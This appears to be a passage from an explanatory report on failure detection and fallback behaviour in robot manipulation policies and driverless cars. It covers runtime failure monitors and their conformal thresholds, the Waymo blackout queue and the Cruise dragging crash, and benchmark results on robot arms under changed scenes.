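One kind of score measures how much a policy's actions disagree. Many robot policies are partly random, so a monitor can draw several actions for the same camera image and measure how widely they vary. Many policies also plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a related method, STAC, which measures how much two successive plans differ where they overlap. STAC can't work for a policy that produces only one action at a time, because its outputs don't overlap.

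Disagreement among a policy's sampled actions is an imperfect sign of trouble. A robot that could equally well pick up a cup by the handle or the rim will produce scattered actions when nothing is wrong. *LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) notes that sampled actions may scatter because several behaviours are valid or because control is locally unpredictable. The opposite error is worse for safety. A policy that has mistaken a bottle for a cup may choose the same wrong action every time, with no disagreement to detect.

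The other main kind of score comes from inside the policy. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a monitor of this type for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a model pretrained on images and text. Such a policy turns each camera image and instruction into a long list of numbers, its internal features, and then turns those into movement. When the researchers plotted these features for one policy on ten simulated tasks, failed attempts at different tasks clustered in the same region. In one attempt, the features entered this "failure zone" at about the time the robot dropped a pot, halfway through the task.

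The monitor is trained on recorded attempts labelled only as successes or failures, with no record of when things went wrong. A small network of one or two layers learns to give high scores to the features from failed attempts and low scores to those from successful ones. One version scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so evidence of trouble accumulates. The other processes the features in sequence and outputs a score between 0 and 1. While the robot works, the monitor computes a new score each time the policy plans. If the score crosses the threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

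FAIL-Detect, also from 2025, trains without failed attempts, so nobody has to let a robot break things to collect data. It treats failure detection as a search for unfamiliar situations. A network learns what successful attempts look like, and the score measures how far the current attempt departs from them. However, *SAFE* argues that general-purpose robots constantly meet new tasks, which are unfamiliar without being failures.

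### Setting the threshold

Both systems set their thresholds with conformal prediction, which uses past scores to limit the rate of false alarms. In a simplified version, the robot completes 99 attempts successfully, and the monitor records the highest score from each. The threshold is the 90th of these scores, ranked from lowest to highest. The highest score from another successful attempt under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in that ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the attempt has a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm.

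This argument holds whatever the score measures and however its values are distributed, which is why researchers like the method. *SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes over the course of a task. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of the successful attempts plus a margin, chosen so that the score of a new successful attempt stays below the threshold throughout the task with probability 1 − *α*. The user picks *α*, the tolerated rate of false alarms.

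The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never sounds an alarm satisfies it, so researchers need experiments to measure what share of failures a monitor catches. Combining monitors can also raise the false-alarm rate. *VLA-FAIL* sounds an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. This should catch more failures, but if each score has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

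The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and sounds a false alarm on 10% of successes. If the robot fails at half its attempts, roughly the failure rate of 2025 policies on unfamiliar tasks, 89% of alarms are correct. If it fails once in a hundred attempts, only about 7% are. As the robot improves, the same monitor becomes a nuisance, and its operators will be tempted to raise its threshold or silence it.

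### How well the monitors do

*SAFE* reports its simulation results as the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would get 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The tests used the policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, three of which the researchers held back at random. They also tested a version of π0 in a second simulator.

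| Score | Average, tasks used in training | Average, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, scoring each moment separately | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, reading the sequence | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| LogpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| RND, tested in FAIL-Detect | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| STAC | 63.5% | 65.1% |

LogpZO and RND had done best in FAIL-Detect's own evaluation, which used policies trained for a single task. On several tasks at once, they held up fairly well when the tasks were familiar but lost almost nine points each when the tasks were new. That fits the objection about unfamiliarity, but the comparison deserves some caution because the makers of a competing monitor designed it for the setting their monitor was built for.

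The averages hide large differences between policies. On unseen LIBERO tasks, STAC reached 85.3% with π0-FAST, slightly ahead of both versions of SAFE, but 47.9% with π0, slightly worse than guessing. A score that works on one robot policy may therefore not work on another. Even 78% is far below what a safety engineer would want, since it means that more than one pairing in five is ranked in the wrong order.

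These figures also do not show whether an alarm came in time. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines the aim of a monitor as few false alarms and a short average time to detection. *FailureSpot* (2026) plots the trade-off between the two by changing *α* in steps and comparing the average detection time with the time at which failures actually began. But an average detection time can make a monitor look better than it is, because the usual definition includes only the failures it caught. A monitor that catches one failure in ten after two seconds will look faster than one that catches all ten after an average of four seconds.

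*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) deals with this by marking the onset of each failure, the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets so stuck that someone needs to step in. An alarm counts only if it comes at or before the onset. The researchers' monitor, VLA-TuG, builds directly on SAFE. It reads the internal features of two newer policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and was developed using 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones.

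The main change Podolinsky and colleagues made to the training data was to cut each failed recording at the onset of failure, so that the monitor learns only from what came before. A monitor trained on whole recordings may learn to recognise failures that have already happened, for example by spotting a dropped cup on the floor. On unseen tasks, the change improved their measure of early detection, which compares monitors at equal rates of false alarms, by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each step.

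It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which could help a robot choose a correction instead of just stopping. On unseen tasks, its top three predictions included the correct type up to 44% more often than those of a baseline that relied on the most common types. In trials on real robots, using the alarms and predicted types to steer the policy raised its success rate.

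An alarm at the exact moment of onset still counts as early by this definition, so the measure doesn't show how much warning the system gave. This matters less for a robot arm than it would for a car, because a fumbled grasp often leaves time to recover. Lou and colleagues' policy, LM-X, estimates its progress and how reliable its next movement is, and it gave an average of 1.54 seconds of warning before a failure. That is plenty for a robot that halts by itself, but too short for the driver in the dust cloud, who needed 2.5 seconds just to reach the brake.

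The average warning was only 0.93 seconds without large-scale pretraining, which is some evidence that pretraining can make failures easier to predict. However, the pretraining data included more than 1,000 hours of failed attempts, labelled for outcome and progress, and the policy learned to predict those labels during pretraining. The extra 0.6 seconds of warning may come more from this practice at recognising failure than from the breadth of the data.

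Another way to gain time is to assess a movement before the robot makes it. *ReAP* (2026) trains a detector to recognise failure from camera images, then trains a model to predict how a proposed action would change what the detector picks up. The monitor can then raise an alarm before the arm acts. This helps only as far as the predictions are right, and they too come from training data.

### When the guarantee lapses

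The argument for the conformal threshold assumed that the new attempt took place under the same conditions as the 99 old ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 attempts is equally likely. The argument no longer holds under a distribution shift, and such shifts are a large part of the reason for having a monitor.

A change in conditions can make the monitor fail in two ways. Suppose a robot moves from a bright laboratory to a dim kitchen, and the darker images raise the scores of all its attempts, good and bad. If 40% of its successful attempts now cross the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 40%, regardless of the rate set during calibration. The shift may instead lower the scores. A washed-out image might produce much the same features as an empty table, so the monitor raises no alarm while the arm knocks things over. The false-alarm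 rate still meets its target, so checking that rate alone would not reveal the problem. The Tesla crashes that came with no alert outwardly resemble this second failure, though the regulator has not established why the system missed the conditions. It has asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data.

One answer is to include the expected shifts in the calibration data. SAFE-CAST, a successor to SAFE, adds sets of altered images and instructions to both the training and the calibration of the monitor, according to *VLA-Scope* (2026). The threshold then allows for dim kitchens, for example, if the altered images include them. VLA-Scope instead predicts the category of shift from the first image and the instruction, then uses that category with the robot's movements and internal features to estimate whether the attempt will fail. Neither approach protects much against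 a kind of shift that nobody listed.

Operators can also recalibrate the monitor on site. A 10% false-alarm limit requires only nine successful attempts in the new conditions, with the threshold set at the highest score among them. A 1% limit requires 99. Operators have to collect these attempts before they can trust the monitor, which is easy for an arm that stacks cups but difficult for a car in fog, and the fog may have changed by the time they finish.

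Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate for missed failures as well as false alarms. Their method tests many candidate thresholds on the calibration attempts and certifies those for which the data support both a false-alarm rate below one chosen level and an early-detection rate above another. On familiar tasks, both targets held every time the method certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of the time for other monitors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified cases, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for the other monitors.

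That is a large improvement, but in the worst setting the promised limit on false alarms failed more often than it held. An engineer could reasonably use such a monitor to decide when a warehouse arm should pause and ask for help, but it would be a mistake to treat the certified rate as a safety figure for conditions outside the calibration data. Lou and colleagues similarly note that LM-X's training objective does not certify safety in unfamiliar conditions.

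All monitors that read a policy's own features are also limited to the information that the policy's sensors supply. If glare erases a lorry from the image, neither the driving software nor the monitor can detect the lorry from that image. The monitor may still detect the glare, which is the purpose of Tesla's system. A second kind of sensor can help, because a radar echo from something the cameras do not show is itself a reason for concern. But radar also returns echoes from bridges and road signs, which cause false alarms, and engineers would still have to decide which sensor to trust when the two disagree.

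## When stopping is the fallback: the San Francisco blackout and the Cruise dragging

A driverless car that detects trouble usually stops. Engineers call the state it should reach a minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, in which the standards body SAE International sets out the levels of driving automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) follows SAE and defines the term as a condition to which a person or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed.

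The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. The definition is also based on crash risk, so it leaves out harm such as a blocked ambulance.

### Whether any stop will do

The right way to stop depends on the fault as well as the surroundings. The standards body BSI gives two examples in its entry *Minimal risk condition*. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might stop immediately.

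It is less clear whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2022), proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best stop the driving system can manage, given its own faults. The expected condition is the stop a working system could manage in the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may only be able to stop in its lane, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed even if it made the best stop it could.

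Smith argues that the definition of level 4 automation is circular without this distinction. A level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas a level 3 car may need a person to take over. But if any stop the car can manage counts as a minimal risk condition, then any car that reliably brakes to a halt when nobody takes over is level 4, and level 3 no longer exists. Smith would therefore require, at minimum, that the car stop outside active lanes unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than its driving system, prevents it.

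### Waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car but does not drive it. The car then waits until somebody answers, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services.

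The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, the requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about two per car. Some reports misread this total as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams and erratic human drivers, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals.

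Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. They worked well in smaller outages, but that was weak evidence that they would work in a large one. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the problem should have been obvious, because "California loses power all the time".

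### How a queue can fail suddenly

A fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet. A hypothetical company has 600 cars in a city and 20 remote assistants. Each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so the team can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car needs help about once an hour, so the fleet makes about 10 requests a minute. About five cars are waiting at any moment, and each gets its answer in 30 seconds. If the requests are independent, the chance that more than 20 cars are waiting at once is less than one in ten million.

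When the lights go out, every car needs help more often. Once all the assistants are busy, they answer 40 requests a minute no matter how many arrive, so each of the 600 cars gets one answer every 15 minutes. A car that drives for 10 minutes between requests then waits five minutes for an answer.

| Driving time between requests | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 |
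| 20 minutes | 30 seconds | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 |

When the driving time between requests falls from 20 minutes to 10, the wait becomes ten times as long. The fleet is brittle, although each car behaves as cautiously as before. A test with a single car would not reveal the threshold, because each request from one car is always answered in 30 seconds.

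A real queue could be worse, because stationary cars can block each other. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking others. The assistants may then have to free certain cars before others, which is hard if the system treats every car as a separate case.

The company in the example has several ways to get back below the threshold. At 10 minutes between requests, it could clear the queue by doubling the number of assistants or, without extra staff, by halving the number of requests. Withdrawing half the cars would also work, though in a blackout those cars would have to cross more dark junctions on their way to park. In a set of company letters that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published in 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox says it reduces the number of cars available to passengers, or brings in more staff, if its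 remote assistants become too busy.

The number of dark signals alone probably doesn't explain Waymo's backlog. According to Waymo's letter in the same set, about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, and an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If each request took 20 seconds, 70 people could answer 210 a minute. The 7,000 crossings averaged only about 11 a minute over 11 hours, and would have come to about 117 a minute even if they had all happened within one hour.

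Several other things could have caused the delays. The assistants may have needed much longer than usual to assess each junction, or the cars may have sent several requests per crossing. Waymo certifies its assistants for particular types of request, so perhaps only some of them could answer these. Soon after the blackout, Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and reassigning requests could make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would cause. The data needed to decide between these explanations are not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

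Some experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the assistants. A Waymo car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. The cars that stayed at junctions seem to have had no similar fallback for when they were still in contact but had received no answer. A time limit on the wait, after which a car would either treat the junction as a four-way stop or pull over, might have prevented many of the longer stops.

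### Blocked emergency routes

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the blackout. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. These details come from a March 2026 public hearing, as summarized by SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority.

Waymo runs a telephone hotline so that emergency workers can ask the company to move a car. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times during the blackout, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The blackout therefore slowed the hotline at the same time as it left cars stuck. Firefighters and police officers moved at least two of the cars themselves.

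Engineers call this correlated failure, where one cause makes many parts of a system fail together, including parts meant to back each other up. If a hotline is slow on 1% of days and cars block a road on 1% of days, the two problems would coincide on one day in 10,000 if they were independent, but could coincide on one day in 100 if the same blackouts cause both.

Waymo was not the only cause of the gridlock. The city had advised people to stay at home, and some rail services had been cut back. But Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Koopman worries more about an earthquake, after which thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads when the city most needed ambulances.

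Since the blackout, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and send fewer requests. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

In the invented example, halving the number of requests helped as much as doubling the staff, so the change to the cars could be very effective in the next blackout, but it may do little in other emergencies. Smoke from a wildfire or debris from an earthquake could make hundreds of cars request help with something else, and an alert for dark signals would not detect that. Waymo's remedies for closed lanes and floods had a similar limitation, since they also responded to past failures.

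### The Cruise dragging

In the blackout, stopped cars did harm by staying where they were. Two years earlier, a robotaxi in San Francisco had done much worse harm by moving again after it stopped. On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman used Exponent's report to reconstruct the sequence.

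| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
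| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded mode because of the wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered severe injuries. Exponent found that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking when she entered its lane.

After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether the car should stay put or pull over out of traffic, based on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). In this case it chose to pull over because it classified the collision as a side impact, although the car had hit the woman with its front bumper. A map error also contributed. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the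 outermost lane. Moving would therefore have achieved little even if nobody had been underneath.

The misclassification had both a physical and a software cause. Just before the impact, the woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar sensors. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them after the collision but did not classify or track them. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and investigated before driving on.

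A much cruder check ended the dragging. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, but it detected the slipping wheel and slowed the car to a stop. Without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The case is a good argument for fallbacks that respond to simple physical signs of trouble without first identifying the cause. But the car took five seconds to stop after the wheel began to spin, so the check only limited the harm.

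### The recall and its estimate of risk

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. On 2 November, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems. The update changed how the software chose a response, and Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

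Cruise estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even a failure this rare can happen regularly in a large fleet. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026, and a fleet of that size with Cruise's defect could expect such a collision every two and a half to 25 weeks. This comparison uses only Waymo's mileage and is not evidence about its software.

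The type of failure in the Cruise dragging was more predictable than the crash itself. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through this kind of collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the exact sequence would indeed have been very hard to predict. But a car that hits a pedestrian can easily end up on top of them, and an engineer could have planned for that without imagining how the person came to be there.

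### Whether to wait for a person

In the blackout, Waymo's cars generally recognised the dark signals but waited too long for overloaded remote assistants. The Cruise car relied on a wrong classification and began its fallback, pulling over, without waiting for a person. Its remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. More assistants would not have helped the pedestrian, and better recognition of traffic lights would probably have done little to prevent Waymo's backlog.

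Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. He suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars move by themselves. If so, efforts to avoid stranded cars contributed to the dragging, and the blackout may now push designers toward the same choice.

Waymo's letter to Markey says that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a remote assistant. The letter mentions no exceptions, though there may be some, and Waymo's software may be much better than Cruise's at detecting a person under the car. Still, a car that moves without confirmation relies entirely on its own assessment of the collision, and the Cruise car's assessment in 2023 was wrong.

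A car has much more reason to wait for help after a collision than at a dark traffic light. Collisions seldom happen to many cars at once, so the assistants should have time to answer, and moving too soon can kill somebody. At a dark light, the car already has a safe procedure to follow, and hundreds of others may be waiting for the same assistants. A severe earthquake could cause collisions and dark lights at once, and the assistants would then need to answer the cars that had collided before the others.

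### What the rules require

J3016 defines terms but sets no requirements for how a car must behave. Industry groups are still working on the vocabulary. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), published nine days before the blackout, categorizes the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

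California went further in April 2026 by adopting regulations summarised in the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area off limits during an emergency, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

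The California DMV's deployment rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require a company to submit a safety case before it can deploy its cars. A safety case is a structured argument that the cars are safe, with evidence on matters such as operational safety. A first-time applicant whose cars need no human fallback must also report any times a vehicle became immobilised in the previous 12 months.

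These rules partly cover fleet-wide failure. The 30-second limit and the orders to leave an area address the problem of many cars getting in the way at once, and the DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet. The DMV's summary of the regulations does not mention a minimum number of remote assistants per car, or a test in which a large share of the fleet requests help at the same time. A company could include such a test in its safety case, and the DMV would have good reason to ask for one.

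The orders to leave an area also work only if the cars can move. A car waiting for an answer at a blocked junction may be unable to obey, and it may be the one an ambulance needs to get past. The new rules give a company two minutes to start clearing an area, and Waymo reported 1,593 stops at least that long during the blackout.

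## Robot arms tested under changed scenes

The public figures on robotaxis are too sparse for a severity curve. Robot arms are easier to study this way, at least in simulation, where researchers can repeat a task thousands of times, change one thing about the scene and count the successes.

### What a high score on LIBERO meant

In a simulated manipulation benchmark, a physics program computes how a robot arm and the objects around it move, and renders the images that the robot's cameras would record. The policy receives these images with an instruction, such as "put the alphabet soup in the basket", and returns the arm's next movements. The program then records a success if the soup is in the basket and a failure if it isn't.

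LIBERO (2023) became the most widely used benchmark for vision-language-action models. It has four sets of ten tabletop tasks. Researchers tested the SAFE failure monitor on one of these sets, LIBERO-10. By 2025 the best policies succeeded in about 98% of attempts.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, pointed out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks. The instruction, objects, surroundings and success condition are all the same, and the starting positions differ by amounts that a person can hardly see. A policy could therefore score well by reproducing one motion for each task. To find out how much the scores depended on this, the researchers made larger changes and ran three well-known policies again. These are the success rates on the ten tasks of the LIBERO-Goal set:

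| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Object looks different | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Instruction reworded | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Different surroundings | 98% | 39% | 46% |
| Objects in new positions | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| New task made of familiar parts | 0% | 0% | 2% or less |

π0.5's success rate stayed between 88% and 98% on four tasks and fell to zero on the other six, so its 38% average does not reflect a partial loss across all ten.

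Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and that of π0.5 once it exceeded 0.4. If the unit is a metre, as is usual in such simulators, 0.2 units is 20 cm, which is a long way on a tabletop, and the paper's phrase "small variations" understates the change a little. But a person would find the task barely any harder.

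*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven types of change. Success rates fell most when the main camera was moved or the arm started in a different pose. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose. Changes to lighting and backgrounds had less effect on most of the stronger policies.

The benchmark also sorts its 10,030 altered tasks into five levels by how many of four chosen policies failed each task, from none at level 1 to all four at level 5. The levels therefore don't measure how much the scene was changed. The average success of those four policies falls from 100% to 0% in equal steps by construction, regardless of how they respond as a camera is moved gradually further.

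Policies have since become much better at handling these changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on the altered tasks and 98.2% on the originals. With changed starting poses, its policy reached 96.2%, compared with about 50% for the best policy of 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on all 10,030 altered tasks for a policy that had no additional training on them, and 96.8% on the originals. The collapses of 2025 no longer represent the present state of robot arms, at least for changes made before the robot starts.

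### Changing the scene while the arm is moving

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how policies handle a change in the middle of a task. Each of its 8,000 cases consists of two runs. In the first, the policy attempts the task without interruption. In the second, the simulator repeats the first run's movements exactly until the gripper comes close to the object, then makes one change and lets the policy continue. Because the runs are identical until then, any difference between them comes from the change and what followed it.

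The researchers tested fourteen policies, including several world action models, which predict future observations as well as actions. Every policy's success rate fell, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points.

| What changes | Smallest loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry: the object or its destination moves | 21.2 (SmolVLA) | 52.4 (X-VLA) |
| Observation: the camera shifts or sensor noise begins | 13.3 (HiMem-WAM) | 49.7 (DiT4DiT) |
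| Appearance and clutter: new lighting, textures or distracting objects | 1.2 (X-VLA) | 16.2 (DiT4DiT) |
| Path: an obstacle appears | 1.8 (MolmoAct2) | 8.3 (GR00T N1.7) |

A loss measured in percentage points can make a weak policy look more robust than it is. SmolVLA had the smallest overall loss, 11.0 points, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of undisturbed runs, so its success rate had little room to fall. The change caused failures in 56.1% of the runs that it would otherwise have completed. For MolmoAct2, the most successful policy after a change, the figure was 20.8%.

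The most extreme result was for Fast-WAM, a world action model whose success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when sensor noise was added. This doesn't show that the drop was sudden, because the comparison is between no noise and the benchmark's chosen amounts of noise, and success may have declined steadily in between.

Different policies tend to have the same weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight changes by how much each one hurt a policy, then compared the rankings for every pair of policies. The mean rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With eight changes, this means that two policies typically ranked the same change about one and a half places apart. Moving the target object was the worst change for eleven of the fourteen policies. Someone who had tested a few of these policies could therefore make a decent guess about which changes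 would hurt another, but would have been wrong about the worst change for Fast-WAM, which was noise.

### Whether the timing matters

A mid-task change could hurt performance because the new scene is harder, or because the change interrupts a movement that the policy planned for the old scene. The paired runs combine these two effects. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) separated them with a third run.

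The test uses CALVIN, an older simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row. One run has no change, another has the change in place when the affected instruction begins, and in the third the change arrives while the arm is moving. All three share the same movements up to the start of that instruction. Averaged over ten policies, success on the affected instruction was 69.9% without a change, 60.5% with the change in place from the start and 63.0% with a change mid-movement. The changed world therefore cost 9.3 points, and meeting it late gave back 2.4. (These averages include cases in which the planned change never occurred, for instance because the robot had already failed, so an actual change cost more.)

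Changes to what the robot sees, such as noise, lighting or a shifted camera, lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-movement. The timing of changes to the objects or the robot itself had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.6 points and a 95% interval from −2.2 to +0.9.

A late camera fault probably does less damage because the arm has already covered part of the distance with a clear view. Pakdamansavoji tested this by returning the arm and the policy's memory to where they were at the start of the instruction while leaving the fault in place. All ten policies then did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than without the rewind. Some of that loss came from having fewer steps left in which to finish the task.

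In the *LIBERO-MAX* tests, the three policies that Zhang and colleagues checked also handled a camera shift better when it happened mid-task than when it was present from the start. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the original view, 12.4% with the mid-task shift and 1.3% with the shift from the start.

A policy can complete an instruction after the scene changes without having adapted to the change. In CALVIN, the change stays in place for the rest of the chain of instructions. Among cases where a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next instruction with the change than without it, a drop that a test ending at the first success would have missed.

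### Raising the severity in steps

To draw a severity curve, researchers need to test several sizes of the same change. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one policy, GR00T N1.5, in a simulated kitchen under four changes, each at three sizes. They screened 16 tasks and kept the four that the policy completed at least 12 times in 20 under normal conditions: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls and washing lettuce. Each condition has 80 runs, each paired with an unchanged run that has the same starting scene and random seed.

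Average success without any change was 73.8%. The table gives the points lost.

| Change | Mild | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot base displaced (random offsets with a spread of 2, 5 or 10 cm, and 2°, 5° or 10° of rotation) | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Main camera turned (by up to 2°, 6° or 10°) | 0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Images blurred (blur width 1, 2 or 4) | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |
| Lights dimmed (to 80%, 60% or 40%) | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

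Success falls gradually as the spread of base displacements grows. The loss per centimetre of spread is 3.8 points up to 2 cm, 2.5 points between 2 and 5 cm, and about 2.3 points between 5 and 10 cm. An abrupt failure would show little loss at first and a steep drop later. The result for mild displacement is uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero.

A smooth decline in average success can hide a sharp threshold. Suppose a robot always succeeds when its base is within 10 cm of the right spot and always fails beyond that. Random offsets with the same three spreads would make it fail in roughly 0%, 14% and 61% of runs, which would look like a gradual decline on a chart. Plotting success against the actual offset in each run would show the 10 cm limit.

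The tasks also responded differently to the displaced base. Rinsing the sink lost 25, 40 and 55 points as the spread grew. Soaking the pan lost 5, 20 and 5. With only 20 runs per task, a few lucky attempts can produce such a reversal.

Luck may also explain why turning the camera by up to 10° did less damage than turning it by up to 6°. At the middle level (up to 6°), 21 successful runs became failures and 6 failures became successes, a net loss of 15. At the strong level (up to 10°), the counts were 18 and 7, a net loss of 11. This difference of four runs is weak evidence that a larger turn is easier, and more likely means that three levels and 80 runs are too few to establish how the size of the turn affects success.

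Blur produces the clearest and least graceful decline. As blur increases, success drops to 55.0%, 22.5% and then zero, with the steepest fall per unit of blur in the middle. Wang and colleagues also checked how far each failed run got, which shows whether the robot still did anything useful. Under mild blur, 36.4% of the newly failed runs ended before the robot had completed the first stage of its task, and under strong blur all of them did.

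Dimming the lights had almost no effect on the average result, but at each level of dimming, between 12 and 18 of the 80 runs changed outcome, some for the better and some for the worse. A forecast that dim light makes little difference would therefore be accurate over many runs but unreliable for any single run.

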